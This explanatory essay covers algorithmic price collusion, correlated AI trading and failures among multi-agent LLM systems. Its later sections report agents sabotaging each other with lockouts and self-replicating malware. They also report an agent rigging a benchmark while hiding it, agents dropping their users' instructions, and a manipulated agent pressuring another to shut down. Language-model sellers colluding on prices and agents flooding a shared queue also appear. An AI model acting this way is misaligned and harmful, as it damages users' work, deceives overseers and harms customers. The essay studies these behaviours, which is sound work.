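These measures have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, the price bands caused more than 1,200 halts, many of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Because some of those shares were also halted or slow to open, traders found it hard to work out what a fund was worth, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days. Trading resumed in an orderly way each time. Prices stayed low for weeks, though, because a halt can interrupt a spiral between programs but can't undo a fall caused by bad news.

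Badly chosen thresholds for halting trading can add to the selling. China's exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the market shut. The rule closed the market on two of its first four trading days in January 2016, and regulators then suspended it.

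### Many firms with the same model

The booksellers and the traders of 2010 ran different rules that reacted to each other. Financial authorities now also worry about many firms using the same AI model, or similar models trained on the same data, and all reacting to an event in the same way. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that this could lead firms to take similar positions and then sell at the same time in a crisis.

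An invented example shows why average sales are a poor guide to this danger. Suppose each of ten funds has a 10% chance of selling 5,000 E-minis on any day. Average sales are 5,000 contracts a day whether or not the funds decide independently. If they do, the chance that all ten sell on the same day is one in ten billion. If all ten follow one model, they all sell together on one day in ten, and 50,000 contracts arrive at once. The fast and slow intermediaries that Kirilenko and colleagues studied never held more than 6,000 contracts.

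Real funds would differ in their holdings, their limits and the people who check their trades, so even a shared model wouldn't make them trade identically. It is also hard to know how many firms depend on the same model. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee called on regulators to run stress tests for a market shock driven by AI. Such a test would have to examine many firms' models together, because each fund's sale of 5,000 contracts looks safe on its own.

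## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' fixed rules produced a price too absurd to do much harm. Programs that learn can instead settle on prices that are moderately too high, which customers are less likely to notice and more likely to pay. In simulations, pricing programs with no knowledge of their market and no way to communicate often arrive at prices above the competitive level, even though each is designed only to earn as much as possible for its owner.

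### Competition on price

In what economists call a *Bertrand game*, rival firms set prices and customers choose between them. If two shops sell identical goods that cost them $1 each, either shop can win all the customers by charging a cent less than the other, so the price falls until it is close to $1. If the products differ a little, as two brands of cola do, some customers stay with the more expensive one, and the undercutting stops at a higher price.

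The table shows each firm's daily profit in an example of this second kind, with 100 potential customers and a cost of $1 per item. The profits come from a standard demand formula that is also used in the best-known experiments with pricing algorithms.

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.30 | $22.30 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
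| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.17 | $19.99 |

When both firms charge $1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge $1.93. But if both firms charge $1.93, A can do better by dropping to $1.66 and taking some of B's customers. B has the same incentive, so in a market that opened for a single day both would end up at $1.47.

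In real markets, firms can change their prices again the next day. Suppose that B would respond to any price cut by charging $1.47 from then on. A would gain $7.42 on the first day and lose $11.45 on every later day, so undercutting would pay only if A valued tomorrow's dollar at less than about 39 cents today. Two patient firms can therefore keep prices high without speaking to each other, if each expects the other to retaliate. Economists call this *tacit collusion*. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) points out that many economists count high prices as collusion only if such a threat sustains them.

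### How a Q-learning program chooses a price

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether programs could learn to keep prices high by themselves. They used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table. Each row is a situation, here the pair of prices that the two firms charged last time, and each column is a price the program could charge next. Each cell holds the program's estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. With 15 permitted prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

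After every round the program updates one cell:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the price the program charged, π is the profit it earned and s′ is the situation that followed. The last term, max Q(s′, a′), is the highest estimate in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets, and δ is the value today of a dollar earned in the next round. Each update moves the old estimate slightly towards the profit just earned plus the best the program can now expect from later rounds.

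Suppose that α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, and the cell for undercutting a rival at $1.93 stands at $650. The program undercuts and earns $41. Its estimate for the new situation is only $620, because the rival has usually followed such a cut with a low price of its own. The experience is worth 41 + 0.95 × 620 = $630, so the cell falls to 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × 630 = $647. After many such rounds, another price may have the highest estimate in that row, in which case the program stops undercutting, even though nobody programmed in anything about retaliation.

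A program also has to experiment, because if it always chose the price with the highest estimate, it would never test the others. Calvano and colleagues' programs began by choosing every price at random and experimented less over time. In the main experiment, about 67% of choices were still random after 100,000 rounds, and about 2% after a million.

### High prices and the forced price cut

The researchers ran 1,000 sessions with two programs in the market from the table, and stopped each session once neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result with the *profit gain*:

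Δ = (π̄ − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

In this formula, π̄ is the average profit per firm at the end, π_N is the profit at the competitive price and π_M is the profit at the monopoly price. A gain of 0 means full competition, and a gain of 1 means the firms earn the monopoly profit. The programs' average gain was 0.85. In the example, each firm would earn about $32 a day instead of $22.30.

This held across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, with an average gain between 70% and 90%. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four, and random swings in demand or differences in cost reduced it only moderately. The biggest obstacle was a competitor that kept entering and leaving the market, which pushed the gain below 60%.

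Calvano and colleagues also ran the programs under two conditions in which a threat of retaliation cannot work. In one, the programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not respond to a price cut. In the other, they gave little weight to future profits, so later retaliation could do little to deter a price cut. Prices were close to the competitive level in both cases. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, for example, the profit gain was only 16%.

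In their most influential test, the researchers waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to undercut its rival for a single round and let both carry on as they had learned. The rival cut its price in the next round, and the two then raised their prices back up together. In pairs that had settled at $1.78, the rival dropped to about $1.54, and prices were usually back to normal after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the undercutting program's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, by 3% to 4% on average. Calvano and colleagues called the rival's response a punishment and concluded that the programs had learned tacit collusion by trial and error.

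### Whether the simulation could happen in a real market

With moderate settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take eight years for a shop that changed its price every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* concludes that Q-learning can find collusive strategies only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's aims. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that firms use Q-learning much for real pricing.

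Calvano and colleagues replied that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation first. Simulation would help less than this suggests, because when they gave each trained program a new partner, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. Much of the lost gain returned in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that would still mean tens of thousands of rounds with real customers. A better reply is that faster methods exist. *Algorithmic collusion*, a later note by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), cites work by Frick in which another kind of reinforcement learning reached collusive strategies much sooner.

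The simulated market is very simple. Calvano and colleagues varied one feature at a time, whereas a real shop faces changing costs, new products and unequal rivals at once. They also paired programs of the same type, which may coordinate more easily than programs from different developers.

The high prices disappear if the programs experiment enough, according to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*. But firms choose how much their programs experiment, and they have little reason to choose the amount that suits customers. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2023) models that choice for two firms with Q-learning programs. In every equilibrium, both firms earn more than they would under ordinary competition.

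### Collusion or a failure to learn

A more basic objection is that the programs may keep prices high only because they haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues accept that this can happen and call it *spurious* collusion. In the 2023 note, they tested programs with no memory, which cannot retaliate, in a market where an item cost $1 and customers would pay up to $2. Programs that began with unrealistically high estimates for every price got stuck charging well above cost. Those that experimented at random settled at about $1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. Calvano and colleagues concluded that random experimentation, which they had used in 2020, leads to genuine collusion when the programs can remember past prices and give weight to future profits.

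*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) casts serious doubt on that conclusion. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 market, switched off the learning and examined the finished tables. The high prices appeared again, and so did the reaction to a forced price cut. But when the researchers forced one program to raise its price, the rival reacted with a similar cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. In nine out of ten pairs, the two tables together led back to the same prices from every possible starting point. Such a pair will return to its old prices after any disturbance, so its return after a price cut is poor evidence of a threat.

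Calvano and colleagues already knew about the reaction to price rises and found it puzzling, but they noted that some textbook punishment strategies also respond to rises. They also argued that the programs were not just returning mechanically to their earlier prices. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which looks more like a price war.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's test of whether undercutting is unprofitable gives stronger evidence. A single round of undercutting left the program worse off in 92% of their pairs, much as in 2020. They then calculated the best possible plan against each program's finished table, including plans that keep undercutting or time price cuts to suit the rival's reactions. The best plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that they trained until they met the original stopping rule, the gain was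 smaller, at 10.4%. The programs were therefore missing a chance to earn more, so the threat of retaliation cannot fully explain why prices stayed high. A competitor with better software could also exploit them.

*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) shows mathematically how pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. Each program estimates how profitable different prices are, but gets evidence only about the prices it tries. If the firms happen to charge a high price repeatedly while they experiment, the estimate for that price rises and the estimates for lower prices stay the same. Once experimentation ends, the programs charge the high price permanently. The paper proves that this outcome has a positive probability, although the same process can also lead them to settle on the competitive price.

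*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that consumers are harmed by high prices, whatever method produced them. The method still matters to regulators, because if they look only for threats of retaliation, they will miss programs that keep prices high without them.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to a public authority as it happens. Pricing software that learns from rivals' prices, sales and costs became widely available there in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to *margins*, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

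The researchers had no list of stations that used the software, so they inferred which ones did from their behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a separate article. For each station, the team found the week with the sharpest change in each of four measures: how often the station changed its price in a day, how fast it responded to rivals, how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices, and how strongly it reacted to local weather. If at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other, they counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits when vendors say the software arrived.

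Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could mislead, because an ambitious manager might both buy software and raise margins in other ways. The researchers therefore used differences in adoption between brands. If a large share of a brand's stations adopted the software at about the same time, the brand's headquarters had probably encouraged them, for reasons that had little to do with any one station's manager.

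By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with areas where none did. This pattern is the strongest part of the evidence, because software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors or with rivals that still set prices by hand.

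Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in a working paper that where two rival stations both adopted pricing algorithms, prices rose by about 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank. Margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn. Stations in these areas also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match a price rise.

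The inference has several weak points. A station that began watching its rivals more closely for some other reason could be mistaken for an adopter. If a brand's headquarters introduced the software together with a new pricing policy, the estimate would include the effects of both. The estimates also changed between versions of the study. An early working paper by Assad put the rise in two-station areas at 28%, while the 2021 version put it at 38% and counted 30% of stations as adopters. In every version, the rise appeared only when both stations had adopted the software.

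The data also can't show whether rival stations had bought separate programs or the same one. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems. Some of the effect might therefore come from a shared supplier and not from independent programs learning to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the firms, and recommend that authorities take a census of who uses which software.

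### Language models as pricing agents

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, because it already has general knowledge about business. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as companies that already use generative AI for pricing. The paper's experiments, updated in August 2026, put language models into much the same market that Calvano and colleagues had used.

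Two agents based on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent was given the prices and its own sales and profits from the previous 100 rounds. It also wrote plans and insights to reread in the next round, which is a form of memory-based learning. Its instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a program. The agents could not send messages.

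Prices nevertheless settled above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on a few words in the agent's instructions. One version told the agent to explore different strategies but not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually sells more units. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. The first led to clearly higher prices, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. The added fact in the second version did not give the model new information, because agents with the first version also answered correctly when the researchers asked them about it. A shopkeeper could easily write either version without any thought of coordinating with rivals.

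Fish and colleagues examined the agents' plans to find out why. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and more came from the version with higher prices. They then went back to early rounds of the finished runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on an item that cost $1. A sentence about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The written plans therefore influence the price, but the effect is small and some of it may come from erasing the other notes.

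The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price down or up. Under the instructions that led to higher prices, a 10-cent cut by the competitor was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next round, compared with 0.2 cents under the other instructions. This retaliation is weak, and the figures are correlations from ordinary price changes, not responses to a forced cut. Concern about price wars seems to explain some of the high prices, but probably not all of them.

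Fish and colleagues repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-4, and again found high prices, so greater ability did not remove the problem. The results also held when the agents used different models or when one firm's product was more popular. The market in these experiments is still as simple as Calvano and colleagues' original. The Stanford Computational Antitrust Project's *New Article in Stanford Computational Antitrust* describes a separate simulation by Neves and Bussmann in which prices again stabilised above the competitive level and the outcome differed between English and Portuguese. A regulator who wanted to approve safe instructions would have to test them in every language firms use for them.

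### Trading programs that hold back

Learning programs can also profit by competing less with each other in financial markets, where a million rounds pass quickly because each may last only a fraction of a second. Rogelberg (2025) reports in the Fortune article *'Artificial stupidity' made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised* that researchers at the Wharton School and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology put trading programs into simulated markets and found that they earned profits above the competitive level by not trading aggressively. A trader who knows that a share is too cheap would normally buy a lot of it, which moves the price towards the share's true value. If all the informed traders buy only a little, the price stays wrong for longer and they can keep profiting at other investors' expense.

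The researchers found two routes to this outcome, which match the two sides of the dispute over Q-learning. In one, the programs traded cautiously until a large price swing set off a burst of aggressive trading, which works like a threat. In the other, a program that had once lost money on an aggressive trade avoided such trades from then on, even when they would have been profitable. The researchers called this "artificial stupidity". When every program made the same mistake, they all profited. These were simulations, so they do not show that traders' programs do this today.

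### One vendor's software

Rivals can also end up charging high prices because they hand their pricing to the same company. RealPage, an American firm, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. According to Clark and Ershov, plaintiffs filed more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023, claiming that landlords had used the software to coordinate on higher rents. Lawyers call this arrangement *hub-and-spoke*, with the vendor as the hub and its customers as the spokes.

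A Q-learning program working independently sees only public prices and has to discover by trial and error how its rival reacts. A shared vendor does not need to learn this, because it can collect confidential information from several competitors, such as the rents that tenants actually pay and how many flats are empty, and use it in its advice to all of them. This arrangement also involves contracts, sales presentations and data flows that a court can examine.

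The US Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, RealPage's software may not use competing landlords' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. Because the settlement targets shared data, it would not address two programs that learned to keep prices high using only public prices.

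Guests of Las Vegas hotels sued over software that several hotels used to set room prices. In August 2025, a federal appeals court ruled against the guests, holding that the hotels had not restrained trade merely by independently licensing the same software.

### Laws that look for an agreement

The main American law against price-fixing, section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits a "contract, combination or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Its European counterpart, Article 101 of the EU treaty, covers agreements and "concerted practices", which also require some contact between the firms. Both laws allow a firm to watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them, because a court can hardly forbid this in the way it can forbid secret meetings. It would have to order a petrol station, for example, to ignore the price across the road.

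The requirement made sense when people set prices, because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking. Itay Goldstein, one of the Wharton researchers, told Fortune that looking for communication is "clearly not the way to think about it" when algorithms set prices. Programs that learn independently leave no emails or minutes, and their owners may not know what they have learned. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the competition laws of most countries, even if high prices follow.

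Recent American laws mostly deal with shared software. Since 1 January 2026, California has prohibited anyone from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing a business into following the algorithm's recommendations. Since December 2025, New York has barred residential landlords from setting rents with software that pools information from several owners. Neither law covers separately trained programs that use only public prices and have no vendor in common.

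The position in the EU is similar. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under its owner's control, so a firm cannot escape liability for an illegal practice by blaming the software. But somebody still has to show that the practice was illegal. The AI Act doesn't change this, because its list of high-risk systems includes pricing for life and health insurance but not for petrol, rooms or groceries. In Germany, however, the Federal Cartel Office has been able since 2023 to order changes in a market with a serious and lasting competition problem, without proving that any firm broke the law.

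American officials are also pressing companies to understand their own tools. Daniel Glad of the Justice Department said in a 2026 speech, quoted by Fish and colleagues, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Companies can't rely on asking the model how it will behave. When the researchers asked ChatGPT in October 2024 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, although agents built on GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment.

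Calvano and colleagues see one advantage for regulators, who can demand a copy of a pricing program and test it in a simulated market, which they could never do with a manager. Clark and Ershov suggest running such tests before firms use the software, and flagging any program that responds to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's results show how such a test could go wrong. When they matched programs that had trained with different partners, four-fifths of the price increase disappeared. An inspector who tested one firm's program against a standard opponent might therefore see nearly competitive prices and approve it. The inspector would also need the rival's program, as it was after the two had learned together.

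## Language-model agents with different users in one shared system

A pricing program can affect its rivals only by changing a price, but an agent built on a language model can also send messages, edit files and run programs. Agents that work for different people can therefore interfere with each other in many more places, such as a company's code or a queue for computing time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the resulting failures into three kinds, according to the agents' goals and whether cooperation between them is desirable.

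In *miscoordination*, agents have the same goal but fail to reach it together, as when two self-driving cars swerve into the same lane to avoid a crash. In *conflict*, agents have different goals, and the outcome could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. For example, if every diner's assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, the restaurants look full but most of the tables stay empty. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where they should compete, as sellers' programs do when they keep prices high.

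Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. They thought conflict and collusion might get worse, because these problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. Later experiments only partly support this.

### Agents with the same goal

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with only two for models without the special training. Each specialised driver followed its own rule correctly, so testing it among drivers with the same rule would have revealed no fault.

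Agents can still fail to work together even when they can exchange messages. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add one feature to its own copy of the same software and could message its partner. The researchers then merged the two agents' changes and tested the result. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features.

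The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. The messages reduced clashing edits but did not significantly raise the success rate, because the agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In an exchange quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that a planned edit would clash with its own work, and its partner replied that it would add the whole section anyway. The researchers read 50 failed attempts and attributed 42% to an agent disregarding what its partner had told it, 32% to broken promises and 26% to poor communication.

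Larger teams did worse on a smaller set of 46 tasks, with success falling from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If the agents succeeded or failed independently, a rate of 68.6% for two would imply about 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other more.

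These models date from 2025. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published in August, reports experiments on groups of agents built on newer models. In one experiment, teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The teams built on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of changes to the shared code but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Teams built on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 teams merged most of their changes while also working on shared files. All the games were bad, even when Anthropic assigned roles or made one agent chief executive.

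Sharing information was harder than dividing the work. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, but groups built on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

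Agents coordinate well when they can divide a task into separate parts. Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and let them share findings on a forum. When the agents ran on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately, with about a quarter of the computing budget, found 21. About half of the 266 were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look, and the two groups were about equally efficient in the places they both searched. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to divide a set of goals without discussion. Agents built on five of the seven models agreed on the first try in more than 90% of conflicts. Agents built on the other two, both versions of Llama, did so in 71% and 61%.

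### Three agents, one program and three languages

In its main experiment on conflict, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible tasks. All three were copies of the same Claude model, and each had its own computer. A fourth computer held a program written in Python. Anthropic told one agent to rewrite the program in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript, and did not tell any of them about the others. It ran the experiment 120 times with each model, for four hours each time.

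Every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction. Agents shut down each other's programs, locked each other out and released self-replicating malware, sometimes disguised as another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended.

- **Force.** One agent took away the others' access.
- **Withdrawal.** All the agents but one stopped taking part.
- **Truce.** All three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
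- **No settlement.** The agents were still fighting when time ran out.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98%) ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled, with dozens unsettled for each model. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised in notes, removed their malicious software and asked for a human to step in.

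These results count against the expectation that conflict gets worse as models become more capable, but the 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs, one of its agents locked the others out before restoring their access and agreeing to a truce. A later truce may not help a user whose work an agent has already deleted. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, and that they can take forceful action faster.

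A truce can also fail the agents' users. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which language ran the program fastest. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their users' instructions. Managers whose employees had received such conflicting orders would probably have expected them to ask before settling the matter by a contest.

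The experiment does not show how often such conflicts occur, because Anthropic chose tasks that could not all succeed and gave the agents enough power over the shared computer to shut each other out. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, called conflict under such conditions "a foreseeable outcome" in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*. That is fair, though sabotage was less inevitable than disagreement, since an agent could have stopped and reported the problem. The agents were all Claude models, so the results may not apply to other companies' models or to a mixture of them.

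Agents sometimes cooperate even when their interests differ. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), six players paid into a shared fund and risked losing all their savings if it missed its target. Most of the models tested paid roughly their fair share, even when there was no risk. Several correctly identified the better choice at each level of risk but kept paying the same amount. This looks more like a fixed habit than a response to the situation, so it may not carry over to other tasks. Hammond and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which agents shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even the best models of 2024 avoided using up the resource in only 54% of runs.

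### When copies of a model make the same choice

Three copies of one model can work against each other when their instructions differ, but copies with the same instructions tend to make the same choices, even when they have many options. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked agents to write stories on any subject, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another test, more than half the agents chose to build one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned each other.

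The tendency that produces harmless repeated titles can also overload a shared system. Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

An invented example shows that each agent had a reason to do this. Suppose that a system accepts ten jobs a minute, chosen at random from the requests it receives, and that ten agents each send one request a minute. The system accepts one job from each agent. If one agent starts sending 30 requests a second, it sends 1,800 of the 1,809 requests that arrive each minute, and nearly all the accepted jobs are its own. Once the other nine copy it, each agent is back to about one accepted job a minute, but the system now receives 18,000 requests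 a minute. If handling them takes up capacity, it will accept fewer jobs than before.

Ten copies of one model acting for different users may all come up with the same trick within seconds, whereas a group of people would probably include some who waited or phoned the system's operator. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, but this depends on the agents following them. The operator could also limit how often each agent may make requests. Like a trading halt on a stock exchange, this works without any agreement between the agents.

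Buying models from several AI companies may provide less variety than it seems to. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) cites research that found remarkably similar behaviour in models from different companies, perhaps because their training data overlaps.

Similarity can also help agents cooperate. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A player who knows that the other reasons the same way might conclude that both will make the same choice, so cooperating is better. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in five games of this kind. Agents typically betrayed each other, but they cooperated more when the researchers told them they were similar. In Anthropic's version of the game, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy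 and betrayed each other at the same time, so similarity alone was not enough to produce cooperation.

Cooperation between sellers harms their customers. Anthropic put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, the price-competition game used in the earlier studies of pricing algorithms, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

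The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matched prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. How far the price stayed above the wholesale cost matters more, but Anthropic gives no figure for this in the version without messages.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

Anthropic's agents had set tasks and mostly interacted with each other. In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied a less controlled setting in *Agents of Chaos*. They ran six agents around the clock, each with its own computer, email account and lasting memory. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, and many tried to make them misbehave. Most of the resulting failures involved one person and one agent, but in several cases one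 agent affected another.

The most serious case began when a researcher who did not own the agent Ash persuaded it to write a "constitution" with him. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the text. He added invented holidays with instructions for what to do on them. Ash refused about half the time at first, but always complied after he reworded the instructions. It removed people from the Discord server and sent another agent, Flux, manipulative emails intended to make Flux shut down. Ash also shared the link with a third agent without being asked, which could have given the researcher influence over that agent too.

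In another test, a researcher told Ash and Flux to reply to each other's messages. They continued for about an hour, using computing time their owner was paying for, and designed a procedure for coordinating agents without being asked. Another time, Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its source code for comparison. It resolved the confusion after about six minutes.

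Agents can also reinforce each other's mistakes. A researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. Both correctly rejected the message. But they checked the claim by asking the person using the Discord account whether he was really their owner, and an impostor would also have said yes. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further evidence, although both had relied on the same faulty check.

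The agents also helped each other. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and they worked out together why the method failed on Mira's computer. One agent refused repeated attempts to make it spread malicious instructions to others.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also did not follow the security advice for the software they used, which says that strangers should not have direct access to an agent. People started most of the agents' actions. The experiment included two models, but the agents in these examples dealt with others that ran on the same model and usually had the same owner, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that work for competing users.

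### Whether memory makes matters worse

An agent that remembers earlier encounters can retaliate for past behaviour or recognise a reliable partner. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. In each game, including the prisoner's dilemma, the players did best as a group if they all cooperated. The researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, up to 80. Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two past rounds but 20.6% when it could see 80.

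A single betrayal soon drops out of a two-round memory but stays in an 80-round memory for 80 rounds, along with all the retaliation that followed. When the researchers replaced the agents' history with an equally long record of cooperation, much of the cooperation returned, so the length of the record was not the main cause of the decline. In the other ten combinations, agents cooperated at least 95% of the time however much they remembered, and their written reasoning referred more often to long-term benefits.

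These agents were copies of fairly small models playing simple games. Hishiki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found a similar split with agents that moved around and played against their neighbours. With long memory, cooperation collapsed when the agents had been assigned different personalities but largely survived when they had not.

Memory can support cooperation if agents tell each other what they remember. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, studied a game in which agents take turns to give and receive, and no two agents meet twice. Giving costs the giver c and is worth a larger amount, b, to the receiver. Since the receiver can never repay the giver, a selfish agent has no reason to give. But if receivers report publicly on how givers behaved, and agents give only to those with a good record, an agent that gives now will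 receive something in the next round. Giving is then worthwhile if

−c + δb ≥ 0, or δ ≥ c/b

where δ is the discount factor, as in the formula for Q-learning. If a favour costs $1 and is worth $3, an agent should give as long as it values next round's dollar at 34 cents or more.

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, two of which never gave anything when there were no public reports. With reports, cooperation improved across the eight, and agents gradually stopped giving to those that never gave. The mathematics also allows an outcome in which everybody ignores the reports and nobody gives. If the agents know which round is the last, selfish agents have no reason to give in that round, and therefore none in any earlier round.

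Outside a game, reputations also depend on stable identities, accurate reports and agents that act on those reports. *Agents of Chaos* shows how each can fail. A researcher took over Ash by using its owner's display name in a new channel. Ash also appeared on another agent's list of "arrests" for stealing a password, although a researcher had told Ash the password in confidence. Doug warned Mira that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their computers. Mira promised to refuse them in future, but Shapira and colleagues found no lasting record of this in its memory.

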